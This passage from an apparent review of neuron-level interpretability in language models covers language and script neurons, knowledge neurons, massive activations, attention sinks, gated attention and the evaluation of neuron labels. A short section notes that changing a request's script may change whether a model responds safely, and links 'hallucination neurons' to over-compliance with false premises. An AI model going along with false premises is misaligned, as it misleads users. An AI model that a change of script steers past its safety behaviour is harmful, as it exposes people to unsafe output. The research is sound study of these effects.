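A model can apparently process the same sentence in two scripts while using mostly different "language neurons" for each. The larger models tested, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, could translate much of the romanised text, yet their lists of language neurons still differed between scripts. The romanised text came from an automatic converter, however, and may be harder for models to process than the spellings Hindi speakers use when they type in Latin letters.

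Some neurons do respond to a language regardless of its script. Verma and colleagues trained probes to predict properties such as a language's family and grammar, and the probes worked best on neurons selected for both scripts. They also took the neurons selected only for Hindi in its own script and set them to their average on English. Llama-3.2-1B then switched to writing fluent English, so the fall in its perplexity to 31% of the usual value was not an improvement. In Llama-3-8B, perplexity instead rose almost eightfold.

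### Neurons that languages share

Most of a multilingual model's work may not depend on language-specific neurons at all. Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing Matters*, gave the multilingual model BLOOMZ-7B the same question in ten languages and looked at which neurons were active on the last token. For each question, they put every neuron into one of four classes, then zeroed each class in turn. This table shows the results on a test of whether one sentence follows from another:

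| Class | Active in | Share of neurons | English accuracy without them | German accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-shared | All ten languages | 9.9% | 16.7% | 3.5% |
| Partial-shared | Two to nine languages | 10.3% | 52.9% | 40.4% |
| Specific | One language | 3.1% | 53.7% | 41.7% |
| Non-activated | No language | 76.7% | 36.6% | 31.6% |

With no neurons removed, accuracy was 53.8% in English and 41.8% in German. Removing the all-shared neurons did by far the most damage. The test has three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33%. A score of 3.5% suggests that the model mostly stopped giving any of the three, which would mean it lost something more basic than its ability to reason about German.

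Removing the "non-activated" neurons, whose activations are zero or negative, damaged the model's English about as much as removing a random 75% of all neurons, evidently because small negative activations add up.

Almost no neuron stayed in the same class for every question. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence against earlier work that gives each neuron a fixed label. But we would expect even a neuron that fires mainly on French to change class. If the first neuron in the LAPE table fires independently in each language, it has a 56% chance (0.60 × 0.98³) of firing on French and on none of the other three languages. It has a 38% chance (0.40 × 0.98³) of firing on none of the four, in which case it would count as non-activated. The two kinds of label are compatible if one describes a neuron's average behaviour and the other its behaviour on one token.

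The proportions also depend on which languages the researchers include. With more languages, a neuron is more likely to count as partial-shared and less likely to be active in all of them. Sharing also did not reliably follow language families. On questions about capital cities, German shared about as many neurons with Chinese as with French in the upper layers.

### Neurons for images and for text

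Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, sorted neurons by whether they respond to images or to text. They studied LLaVA 1.5, which turns an image into a series of tokens and processes them alongside the words. For each of its 352,256 neurons, they took the 50 examples with the strongest activations from 23,000 images with descriptions. They rescaled activations from 0 to 10 and classed each example by two rules:

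- The image counts as active if more than four image tokens have an activation above 2.
- The text counts as active if more than two text tokens have an activation above 3.

An example can therefore be visual, textual, multimodal (both active) or unknown (neither). A neuron's "probability" of being visual is the share of its 50 examples that are visual. If 20 are visual, 5 textual, 15 multimodal and 10 unknown, the probabilities are 40%, 10%, 30% and 20%, and the neuron has no clear type.

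About three-quarters of the neurons can't be confidently classified as visual, textual or multimodal. Only 5.4% have a probability above 80% of being visual, 14.2% of being textual and 5.5% of being multimodal, which adds up to about 25%. Another 5.7% have a probability above 80% of being unknown, a label that mainly means the neuron responds weakly.

These neurons are not necessarily polysemantic. One multimodal neuron in the study responds to doughnuts in pictures and to the word for them. If such a neuron's strongest examples sometimes had a strong response only to the image and sometimes only to the text, it would not reach 80% for any type, even though it tracks a single concept. The percentages also depend on the cutoffs, which differ for images and text.

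Neurons labelled "unknown" can still be useful. Removing the 14.6% of neurons that were most clearly unknown cut accuracy on questions about images from 65.6% to 58.9%, while removing the same number at random cut it further, to 54.3%.

### Knowledge neurons

To find neurons for a fact, researchers usually measure how much each neuron contributes to the right answer. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, did this in BERT, an older and much smaller model that fills in blanks, with prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They scored each neuron by integrated gradients:

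score = a × ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα

Here *a* is the neuron's normal activation, P(z) is the probability of the correct answer when the activation is set to *z*, and P′ is the slope of P. As α goes from 0 to 1, the activation goes from zero to its normal value. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the score equals P(a) − P(0), which is how much the probability of the correct answer would fall if only that neuron were set to zero. The researchers approximated the score in 20 steps.

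A high-scoring neuron might respond to the wording of one prompt rather than to the fact. Dai and colleagues therefore wrote about nine differently worded prompts for each fact and kept only neurons that scored highly on most of them. This left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact. The number is small partly because they adjusted the cutoff for each type of fact until the average was between two and five.

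Zeroing a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Changing neurons chosen for their strong activations had almost no effect, so the attribution method finds more influential neurons. But the 29% is not independent evidence that the neurons store the fact, since the attribution score already estimates the effect of zeroing each neuron. The drop is also relative, so if the model gave "Dublin" a probability of 60%, it would fall to about 43%, and "Dublin" might still be the model's first choice.

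Text from the web provides better evidence. When the answer was hidden, the neurons' activation averaged 0.485 on passages that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and about zero on passages that mentioned only the first half. Two neurons for Ireland's capital were much more active on a sentence calling Dublin the capital than on one calling it an iconic destination.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* that knowledge neurons track patterns in how words are used, rather than knowledge. They applied the same method to grammar and found one BERT neuron shared by "this" and "that" and another shared by "these" and "those". The method localised this distinction between singular and plural to as few neurons as it does a fact. Suppressing knowledge neurons shifted the model's probabilities but had only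 a limited effect on which answer it gave.

Niu and colleagues propose two further tests for methods of editing facts. If an edit changes the capital of Canada to Rome, the model should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". If an edit changes what a dentist treats, it should apply to "tooth pain" as well as "toothache". They found that existing editing methods, including one that changes a model's weights instead of its activations, did poorly on both tests.

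Finding grammar neurons doesn't by itself show that the other neurons lack knowledge, since a model could store facts and grammar in the same way. The failed edits are stronger evidence, at least against the idea that a few neurons hold a fact the model can use in any context. Shone and Dunlap likewise found that making newer models get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. The Dublin example fits both accounts, because the sentences that activated the neurons most also contained the phrase "capital and largest city". A sentence such as "the Irish parliament meets in Dublin" would test whether the neurons respond to the fact without the phrase.

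Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, combined attribution with contrast to find neurons in Llama 3 8B that help predict nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. They counted how often each neuron was among the most influential before each kind of word and compared the counts with the numbers expected by chance:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

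Suppose we expect a neuron to be influential before 40 nouns, 40 verbs, 10 adjectives and 10 adverbs, but the actual counts are 60, 20, 10 and 10. Then χ² is 400/40 + 400/40 = 20, well above the 7.8 needed to pass at the 5% level. A classifier using the neurons that passed could reliably predict the next word's part of speech in new sentences. This shows that the neurons carry that information, but a neuron that responds to "the" could also pass, because nouns often follow it.

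### Refusal and hallucination

To find neurons involved in safety, researchers can compare two versions of a model instead of two kinds of text. *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported that about 5% of neurons accounted for most of the difference between models before and after safety training. Copying these neurons' activations from the safety-trained version into the earlier one restored over 90% of the safety performance. In a model the size of Llama 2 7B, 5% is about 17,600 neurons, so the effect is spread across many neurons. Many of the neurons that mattered for safety also mattered for helpfulness, but with different activations, so "safety neuron" is a misleading name for them.

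The script findings may also matter for safety. Earlier studies showed that changing the language or script of a request can change whether a model responds safely. Verma and colleagues suggest that the new script may activate a different set of neurons, even though the request means the same thing. They did not test this on harmful requests.

Gao, Chen and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to find neurons that predict hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. In *H-Neurons* (December 2025), they found that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons were enough to predict when it would hallucinate, including in situations unlike those used to select the neurons. The same neurons were also predictive in the base model, before it was trained to be an assistant.

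When the researchers changed the activations of "hallucination neurons", they found a link to over-compliance, a tendency to go along with the user even when, for example, a question rests on a false premise. The name comes from the contrast used to find these neurons, and "compliance neuron" may better describe what they do.

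## Very large and always-present activations

Researchers classify some activations by how large or constant they are instead of by what they represent. Most of these activations are values of single dimensions, or coordinates, of the residual stream, not of neurons. The residual stream of LLaMA2-7B has 4,096 dimensions, most of which have values below 1 at a typical token.

A few dimensions of the stream stand out, even though nothing in its design makes one dimension more important than another. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites earlier work that attributes this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each dimension.

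### Outlier dimensions, massive activations and attention sinks

An outlier dimension has large values on many or most tokens. Dettmers and colleagues proposed a definition in 2022 that requires a magnitude above 6 in more than 25% of layers and on more than 6% of tokens, in more than 90 of 100 texts.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a single value, in one dimension at one token, whose magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median in that layer's residual stream. In LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 values for a short text meet this definition. The largest is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2. Massive activations in this model occur only in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

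An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of the attention from many attention heads, regardless of what it means. It is a pattern in the attention weights, not in the residual stream.

| Pattern | What is unusually large | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier dimension | One dimension of the stream | Many or most tokens |
| Massive activation | One dimension at one token | Usually the first token, in some models also punctuation or words such as "and" |
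| Attention sink | The attention that heads give to one token | Usually the first token |

Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them contained massive activations. The two can overlap in other models. In Qwen3-235B, dimension 1423 exceeds 1,000 at the first token and is also unusually large at most other tokens, according to Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*. They call outlier dimensions "residual sinks". Their comparison of four released models shows that the patterns don't always occur together:

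| Model | Change to attention | Attention sinks | Massive activations | Outlier dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | No gate or sink term | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No gate or sink term | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3-Next | Gate | Weak | None prominent | Yes |
| gpt-oss | Learned sink term | None on real tokens | No | Yes |

### How the first token becomes a sink

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how massive activations lead to attention sinks in Llama and Qwen models. In Llama 2 7B, this happens in five steps:

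1. The MLP in the second layer adds huge values to a few dimensions at the first token.
2. The stream carries these values forward. Later layers add far less to the same dimensions, so the values barely change.
3. Before each attention step, normalisation turns the token's vector into almost the same vector in every text.
4. Each head computes a key from this vector, so the key is nearly constant too. In many heads, the queries of other tokens match this key better than any other, and the first token becomes a sink.
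5. Near the end of the model, another MLP layer adds values of about the same size and opposite sign, which cancels the massive activations.

The neurons behind the first step are unusual. Most gated neurons have gate and linear input vectors nearly at right angles, but in these neurons the two vectors lie almost along the same line. When the gate is wide open, Swish(z) is close to z, so the activation is roughly proportional to the square of one number. The value added to an affected dimension is about

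λ(s·x)²

Here x is the normalised input, s is a direction of length 1 that the affected dimensions share, and λ is a large constant for each dimension. Normalisation gives x a length of √4096, so (s·x)² is 4,096 if x points exactly along s and about 41 if the cosine between them is 0.1. The layer therefore produces extreme values only for the few tokens whose x aligns closely with s.

*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a single dimension of this MLP's input controls whether massive activations appear. That would fit the account above if s lies mostly along that dimension. Gated neurons aren't essential, because massive activations still developed when Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with plain GELU neurons, or with attention layers in place of MLPs. Without MLPs, the activations were about a sixth as large and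 built up over several layers.

The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention layers apply the same linear map to it in every text, and this pushes its vector into alignment with s. In Llama 3 8B, 99.8% of the tokens in the vocabulary produce massive activations when they come first, but rarely do so elsewhere. Full stops and line breaks can behave similarly because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers.

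Suppose a token's vector has 2,557 in one dimension, −1,507 in another and around 0.2 elsewhere, which are average values from LLaMA2-7B. Normalisation divides the vector by its root mean square, about 46. This gives 55, −32 and around 0.004, so almost nothing remains of what distinguished the token from others.

Attention-switching neurons rely on sinks because a sink's value vector, which a head copies when it attends to the sink, is short. The sink therefore adds little to the head's output, and that addition is nearly identical for every token that attends to it, so it works like a constant bias.

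The relationship between massive activations and attention sinks differs between models. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama. A massive activation at the first token is also not always enough to produce a strong sink. GPT-2 adds a learned constant to its queries, and *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) found that removing this constant alone greatly weakens the sink.

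### Setting the values to zero or to their mean

Massive activations are so rare that they could be harmless accidents of training. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this by changing them once, in the layer where they first appear, and letting the rest of the model run normally:

| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
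| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

(Perplexity is on Wikipedia text, and accuracy is the average over five question-answering tests.)

Zeroing four massive activations ruins the 7B model, while zeroing four typical activations has no effect. Replacing the massive activations with their averages over 100 other texts also does no damage. The model depends on these values being large but makes almost no use of their small variations from text to text.

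Zero ablation would therefore suggest that these activations matter, and mean ablation would suggest that they don't, because the model depends on them but they act as constants.

### Giving heads a way to do nothing

If heads use sinks because their weights must add up to 1, a designer can give them another way to add nothing, such as a gate on attention. *Depth Registers Unlock W4A4 on SwiGLU* (2026) reports that researchers proposed this gate in 2023 as one remedy for outliers, which they had traced to heads that put all their weight on a single token in order to do nothing.

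Another remedy is to give each attention head a learned sink, an extra key and value that don't belong to any token. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 this way, and it performed as well as a standard one but developed no massive activations. Adding a sink token to the start of the text did not prevent them.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a simpler version in two released models. Each head has a learned number b in the denominator of its softmax:

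weight on token *i* = exp(score_i) / (exp(b) + Σ exp(score_j))

Suppose a head can attend to two tokens that both score 0. Without the extra term, each gets a weight of 50%. If b is 3, each gets 1 / (20.1 + 2), or about 4.5%, and the remaining 91% goes to no token.

A gate can instead shrink a head's output after the softmax. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared more than 30 ways of adding gates. The most effective was

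gated output = attention output ⊙ sigmoid(W_g x)

Here x is the normalised stream at the current token, W_g is a matrix of learned weights for that head, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. If every entry of the sigmoid is 0.05, the head adds a twentieth of what it otherwise would. These are the results for a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters:

| Gate | Attention to the first token | Largest activation, averaged over layers | Perplexity |
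|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| On each entry of a head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| One gate per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| On the value vectors, before the head combines them | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| On the output, but the same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |

The best gate also raised accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.8% to 60.8%, and made the model less than 2% slower. The gate added 201 million parameters, but using the same number for extra attention heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953.

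These gains don't show that sinks were harming the model. Gating the value vectors gave more than three-quarters of the improvement in perplexity but left much of the sink in place. Normalising each head's output, without a gate, lowered perplexity to 5.847. Qiu, Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the extra nonlinearity, which lets attention compute things it otherwise couldn't.

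Results on long texts are better evidence that removing sinks helps, though still indirect. At 32,000 tokens, the longest length used in training, models with and without the gate scored almost the same on RULER, a long-context test (79.8 and 79.5). After the researchers extended both models to 128,000 tokens without further training, the gated model scored 58.8 at that length and the other scored 31.7. They suggest that models with sinks adapt poorly when the extension changes how they encode position.

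Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window of one million tokens. It uses gated attention in 24 of its 93 layers and linear attention, which has no softmax, in the other 69. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) point out that published measurements of sinks in gated models stop at 128,000 tokens, and that Kimi K3's report includes only benchmark scores. They couldn't reproduce the effect of gating in models with about one million parameters, but those models are too small for this result to be much evidence about Kimi K3.

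Adding a gate to an already trained model may work less well. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that Qwen3 models given gated attention only during fine-tuning did consistently worse than models fine-tuned with the paper's own method. It suggests that adding the gate this late disrupts what the model has already learned.

### Removing one pattern without the other

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and changed one part of the design or training at a time. The sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are:

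| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Normalise each layer's output as well as its input | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Replace normalisation with DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate each entry of a head's output | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Train only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Normalising the outputs removed most of the massive activations but left the sinks. Training only on later positions made sinks much rarer, while the largest activation grew tenfold. This is good evidence that neither pattern requires the other, even though massive activations normally help create sinks. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* reports that weakening the training signal to the value vectors also suppressed massive activations but not sinks.

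The result for later positions also suggests that some heads use the first token as a sink so they can ignore distant words and specialise in nearby ones. This would be more useful in a model trained to predict from short contexts as well as long ones.

In these experiments, removing either pattern did not increase perplexity. Qiu, Huang and colleagues got a very different result with DynamicTanh, a function that squashes each number separately. Their 2-billion-parameter model trained successfully only at a much lower learning rate, and its loss ended up 0.259 higher, raising perplexity by about 30%. The two groups used different model sizes, data and training settings, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

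Qiu, Huang and colleagues argue that this drawback arises because the model uses the large values. As with entropy neurons, a large value makes normalisation shrink everything else. If 2,000 dimensions each have a magnitude of 1, adding one with a magnitude of 45 shrinks the others by about 30%. The model can therefore use an outlier dimension to control the size of the rest in every layer, not only before the final prediction.

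After normalisation, the model multiplies each dimension by a learned weight, and these weights fit this account. They are usually close to 1, but in one model the weight for the outlier dimension was as low as 0.004, so that dimension affected the size of the others but added very little itself.

Limiting every value in the residual stream to 100 made training fail in a model without gated attention. A model with gated attention trained even with a limit of 10, and its loss rose by only 0.003. The gate had evidently replaced most of what the large values were doing.

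Gated attention does not remove outlier dimensions, which still appear in Qwen3-Next. To reduce them, Qiu, Huang and colleagues added a small gate, called GatedNorm, after each normalisation step. In a model that already had gated attention, GatedNorm lowered the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and slightly reduced the loss.

### Low-precision arithmetic

Large values cause problems when engineers store activations in few bits to save memory and time. Suppose a 4-bit format has whole-number levels from −7 to 7, and one scale must cover every value up to 2,600. Each step is then about 371, so any value with a magnitude below about 186 rounds to zero, which would erase nearly all of the information in the stream.

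Engineers reduce this damage by giving different parts of the data their own scales, or by rotating the vectors so that no dimension stands out. In three comparisons in *Depth Registers Unlock W4A4 on SwiGLU*, simple rounding to 4 bits gave perplexities between 119 and 1,727, while QuaRot, a rotation method, gave about 25 or 26.

Another approach is to train the model to have fewer outliers. Qiu, Huang and colleagues tested this on a 24-billion-parameter model, averaging scores over 11 benchmarks. PreAffine, a simpler alternative to GatedNorm, multiplies each dimension by a learned constant before normalisation, so the large values can come from the constants instead of the residual stream.

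| Added to gated attention | Score at 16 bits | Score at 4 bits | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.71 | 51.23 | 1.48 |
| PreAffine | 52.99 | 50.23 | 2.76 |
| GatedNorm | 54.79 | 53.56 | 1.23 |

(The 4-bit scores include SmoothQuant, a method that shifts some of the range from the activations to the weights.)

The model with GatedNorm scores best at 4 bits, mostly because it was already better at 16 bits. Going from 16 to 4 bits lowers its score by only 0.25 points less than it does without GatedNorm. PreAffine makes this drop larger, even though it reduces outliers in the residual stream, because the large values reappear inside the normalisation step. Every model compared also has gated attention, so the comparison can't show how much gated attention helps at low precision.

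### Dense sparse autoencoder entries

Some sparse autoencoder features also fire on 10% to 50% of tokens, although they are meant to fire rarely. Researchers call these features dense. A dense feature is a learned direction in the residual stream, so it may not match any outlier dimension. It also differs from an always-on neuron, which is part of the model itself rather than the autoencoder.

Dense entries are hard to interpret from the passages that activate them, and some researchers have tried to prevent them by adding penalties during training. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether dense entries come from the autoencoder's training or from the model. The researchers removed the directions spanned by the dense entries from the activations of a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new autoencoder on the result. It learned almost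 no dense entries. When they instead removed the directions spanned by an equal number of ordinary entries, dense ones still appeared.

So dense entries reflect something in the stream, but the test doesn't show that each one has a clear meaning. An autoencoder might use dense entries for any direction in which activations vary a lot, and removing those directions would get rid of the entries regardless of what they represented.

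Many dense entries come in pairs with nearly opposite weights. A pair's score is the cosine of the two entries' input weights multiplied by the cosine of their output weights, so two cosines of −0.97 give a score of 0.94. Most entries that fire on more than 30% of tokens score above 0.9 with some other entry. An autoencoder entry's activation can't be negative, so a direction that the model uses with both signs needs two entries. The two entries are similar to the two poles of a gated neuron.

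Sun, Stolfo and colleagues identified six kinds of dense entry:

| Kind | What it tracks or does | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | Early layers, though distance from the start of the text is tracked throughout |
| Context-binding | Whichever topic is active in the current text | Middle layers |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words such as "the" | Early layers |
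| Nullspace | Directions that barely affect the logits, some of which control entropy | Final layers |
| Alphabet | Promotes or suppresses next tokens that start with a given letter | Final layers |
| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | One pair per layer |

The evidence is strongest for some of the nullspace entries. One pair closely follows the entropy of the model's predictions, and removing it from the stream changes that entropy. The change is much smaller when normalisation is frozen. Stolfo and colleagues had used the same test to identify entropy neurons.

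Context-binding entries are more surprising because their meaning seems to change from one text to another. In one text, a pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it distinguished healthcare from a press conference. The researchers pushed the model towards one entry of a pair and asked another model which entry's examples the resulting text resembled. The other model answered "unclear" 2% to 5% of the time when the examples came from the same text, and 53% to 80% of the time when they came from other texts. A fixed label such as "casino" would be wrong for most texts, but the entries could still have a general meaning that is hard to put into words.

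The six kinds cover fewer than half of the dense entries, and most of the evidence comes from one model. Some of the remaining entries may be noisy mixtures of rarer signals. Still, these results are a good reason not to remove dense entries just because they fire often.

### Distorted similarity scores and probes

A few large dimensions can make unrelated vectors look alike. Suppose two tokens have vectors that are at right angles except for one outlier dimension, where both have a value of 100. If the rest of each vector has a length of 50, their cosine similarity is

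100² / (100² + 50²) = 0.8

A single dimension can account for all of the cosine similarity between two vectors, which would be 0 without it. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) tested for this by removing the one, three or five dimensions that contribute most to cosine similarity and checking how well the new scores matched the old ones. It also repeated an earlier analysis of similarity in language models and found that the results were extremely sensitive to these dimensions.

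Massive activations cause a more extreme version of the problem. In Llama 2 7B, different tokens that carry them have vectors with cosine similarities close to 1. A researcher who compared the first tokens of two unrelated texts in a middle layer would conclude that they mean nearly the same thing.

Averaging over a text doesn't remove the effect of a very large activation. If the first token has a value of 2,557 in one dimension and the other tokens have values near zero, the average is about 51 for a text of 50 tokens and about 13 for one of 200. A probe trained on such averages could learn to detect text length. If the harmful prompts in a dataset were shorter than the harmless ones, the probe might appear to detect harm when it was detecting length.

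Researchers can avoid this problem by leaving out tokens with massive activations before averaging. For outlier dimensions, they can rescale each dimension to the same variance, or check whether their results hold without the few largest dimensions. They should make these changes only to the copy of the activations used by the probe, since the model's computation may depend on the large values.

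## How neuron labels are tested and how they go wrong

Suppose a researcher labels a neuron "days of the week" because the passages that activate it most strongly all mention a day. Those passages are only weak evidence for the label. The evidence would be stronger if the label also predicted the neuron's activations on new text, if the same procedure didn't produce equally good labels for random directions or untrained models, and if other training runs produced a similar neuron. The strongest evidence would be that changing the neuron changes how the model handles days of the week.

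### Reading the strongest examples

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce et al., 2021) showed how much a neuron's label can depend on the choice of text. Its "neurons" are the 768 numbers in BERT's final vector for a sentence, not MLP neurons. The Quora questions that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of a song. The top Wikipedia sentences began with a date and described an event, and the top sentences from novels described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

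The researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences without revealing how they had chosen them:

| Sentences shown | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern | Average number of sentences that fitted it |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 80% | 6.80 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 82% | 6.89 |
| Ten random sentences | 14% | 5.05 |

The patterns were real, but neurons had no more of them than random directions did, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. This is partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. In the same way, the ten northernmost houses in a city may look alike because neighboring houses are often similar, but the ten northernmost houses in another city will look different.

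The result for random directions may not apply to MLP neurons, which are more likely to be meaningful units because they have their own nonlinearity. The problem with datasets applies to both. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) guards against it by checking that a neuron's top examples come from at least two parts of a varied collection of text. Tigges and colleagues searched 10 billion tokens and had agents run experiments on each neuron, which makes it harder to miss a second use. But a large collection of ordinary text can still lack the unusual prompts that testingthewaters considers most important.

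Top examples also can't show that a label is too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, imagine a neuron that fires only on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo:

| Label | Recall: share of the neuron's firings that the label covers | Precision: share of the labelled pictures that make the neuron fire | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
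| Dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

(Overlap is the number of pictures where the label applies and the neuron fires, divided by the number where at least one of these is true.)

Checking a label only against the examples that activate a neuron most strongly measures only recall, so for a neuron that fires on pets, "animal" seems as good a label as "pet". Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures of label quality by making correct labels too narrow or too broad and checking whether the score fell. Only five, including correlation, F1 and overlap, passed both tests.

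### Predicting activations on new text

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) automated both labelling and scoring. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote an explanation. A model then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token, and the score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. A score of 1 means the two rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

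OpenAI generated and scored explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. It reported that over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. The explanations were also worse than those written by people, and OpenAI described most of the well-explained neurons as "not very interesting".

Even the high scores were misleading. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) sampled 300 of the explanations that scored at least 0.8. They generated sentences containing words that fitted each explanation and checked whether the neuron fired, which gave an average precision of 0.64. They also collected text on which the neuron fired and checked whether it fitted the explanation, which gave an average recall of 0.50. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday"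 in another. Among these 300 explanations, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so it didn't help identify the accurate ones.

The original score used only ten passages, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages does is

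1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

The mistake would therefore almost always go unnoticed. A test that deliberately includes "2001" would find it immediately.

Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, which is a strict test. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are in the top or bottom 3% of their range, so some of the firings the explanations missed may have little effect. This could explain some of the low recall but not the low precision, because the neurons would fire on even fewer of the words they were supposed to detect if the threshold were higher.

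Explanations have improved since then. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, recalls that it found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. That figure can't be compared directly with the recent 90% estimate. Tigges and colleagues provide better evidence of improvement. In their test, a neuron's description was enough to write new text that strongly activated the neuron. This test partly measures precision, which the 2023 score barely measured. *NeuronScope* (2026), which uses several agents to explain polysemantic neurons, still scores explanations by correlation, but on held-out text.

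### Random directions and untrained networks

A label can predict activations accurately without describing anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. For each autoencoder, they had Llama-3.1-70B explain 100 entries.

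Each explanation was scored by highlighting tokens in a passage and asking the model whether these were the ones that activated the entry. The score is the probability that the model rates a correctly highlighted example above an incorrectly highlighted one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. In the smaller models, the trained versions scored higher, which agrees with an earlier result from a one-layer model.

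Random networks can score well because they still give each token a consistent vector. An autoencoder entry can fire reliably on "weather" even though the model has learned nothing about weather. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, the scores fell to near chance. They also found that entries' activations were spread more widely across tokens in the deeper layers of trained models, while entries from random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Explanations of random networks could be accurate, but they described the input more than any learned computation.

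Some newer tests are harder for a random network to pass. Tigges and colleagues replaced a neuron's activations with predicted ones and measured how much of the performance lost to ablation this restored. A random network predicts text so badly that it has little performance to lose or restore.

Other new methods still need this baseline. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe a whole activation vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a meaningful explanation, since Heap and colleagues found that reconstruction scores could also be similar for trained and random models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training doesn't directly reward faithful explanations, and they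 checked their case studies with independent methods.

Méloux and colleagues recommend choosing a baseline to suit the claim. Comparing against a fully random network tests whether training matters. Randomly rotating a layer's activations tests whether individual neurons matter, or only the space they span. Resetting one block of the network tests whether the finding depends on what that block learned.

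Searching many neurons for a concept also produces matches by chance. If none of the roughly 459,000 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B were related to the concept, a test at the 5% level would still select about 23,000 of them. Researchers can correct for the number of tests, but this only rules out chance matches. Even a random network can contain real correlations that pass the corrected test.

### Recurrence across training runs

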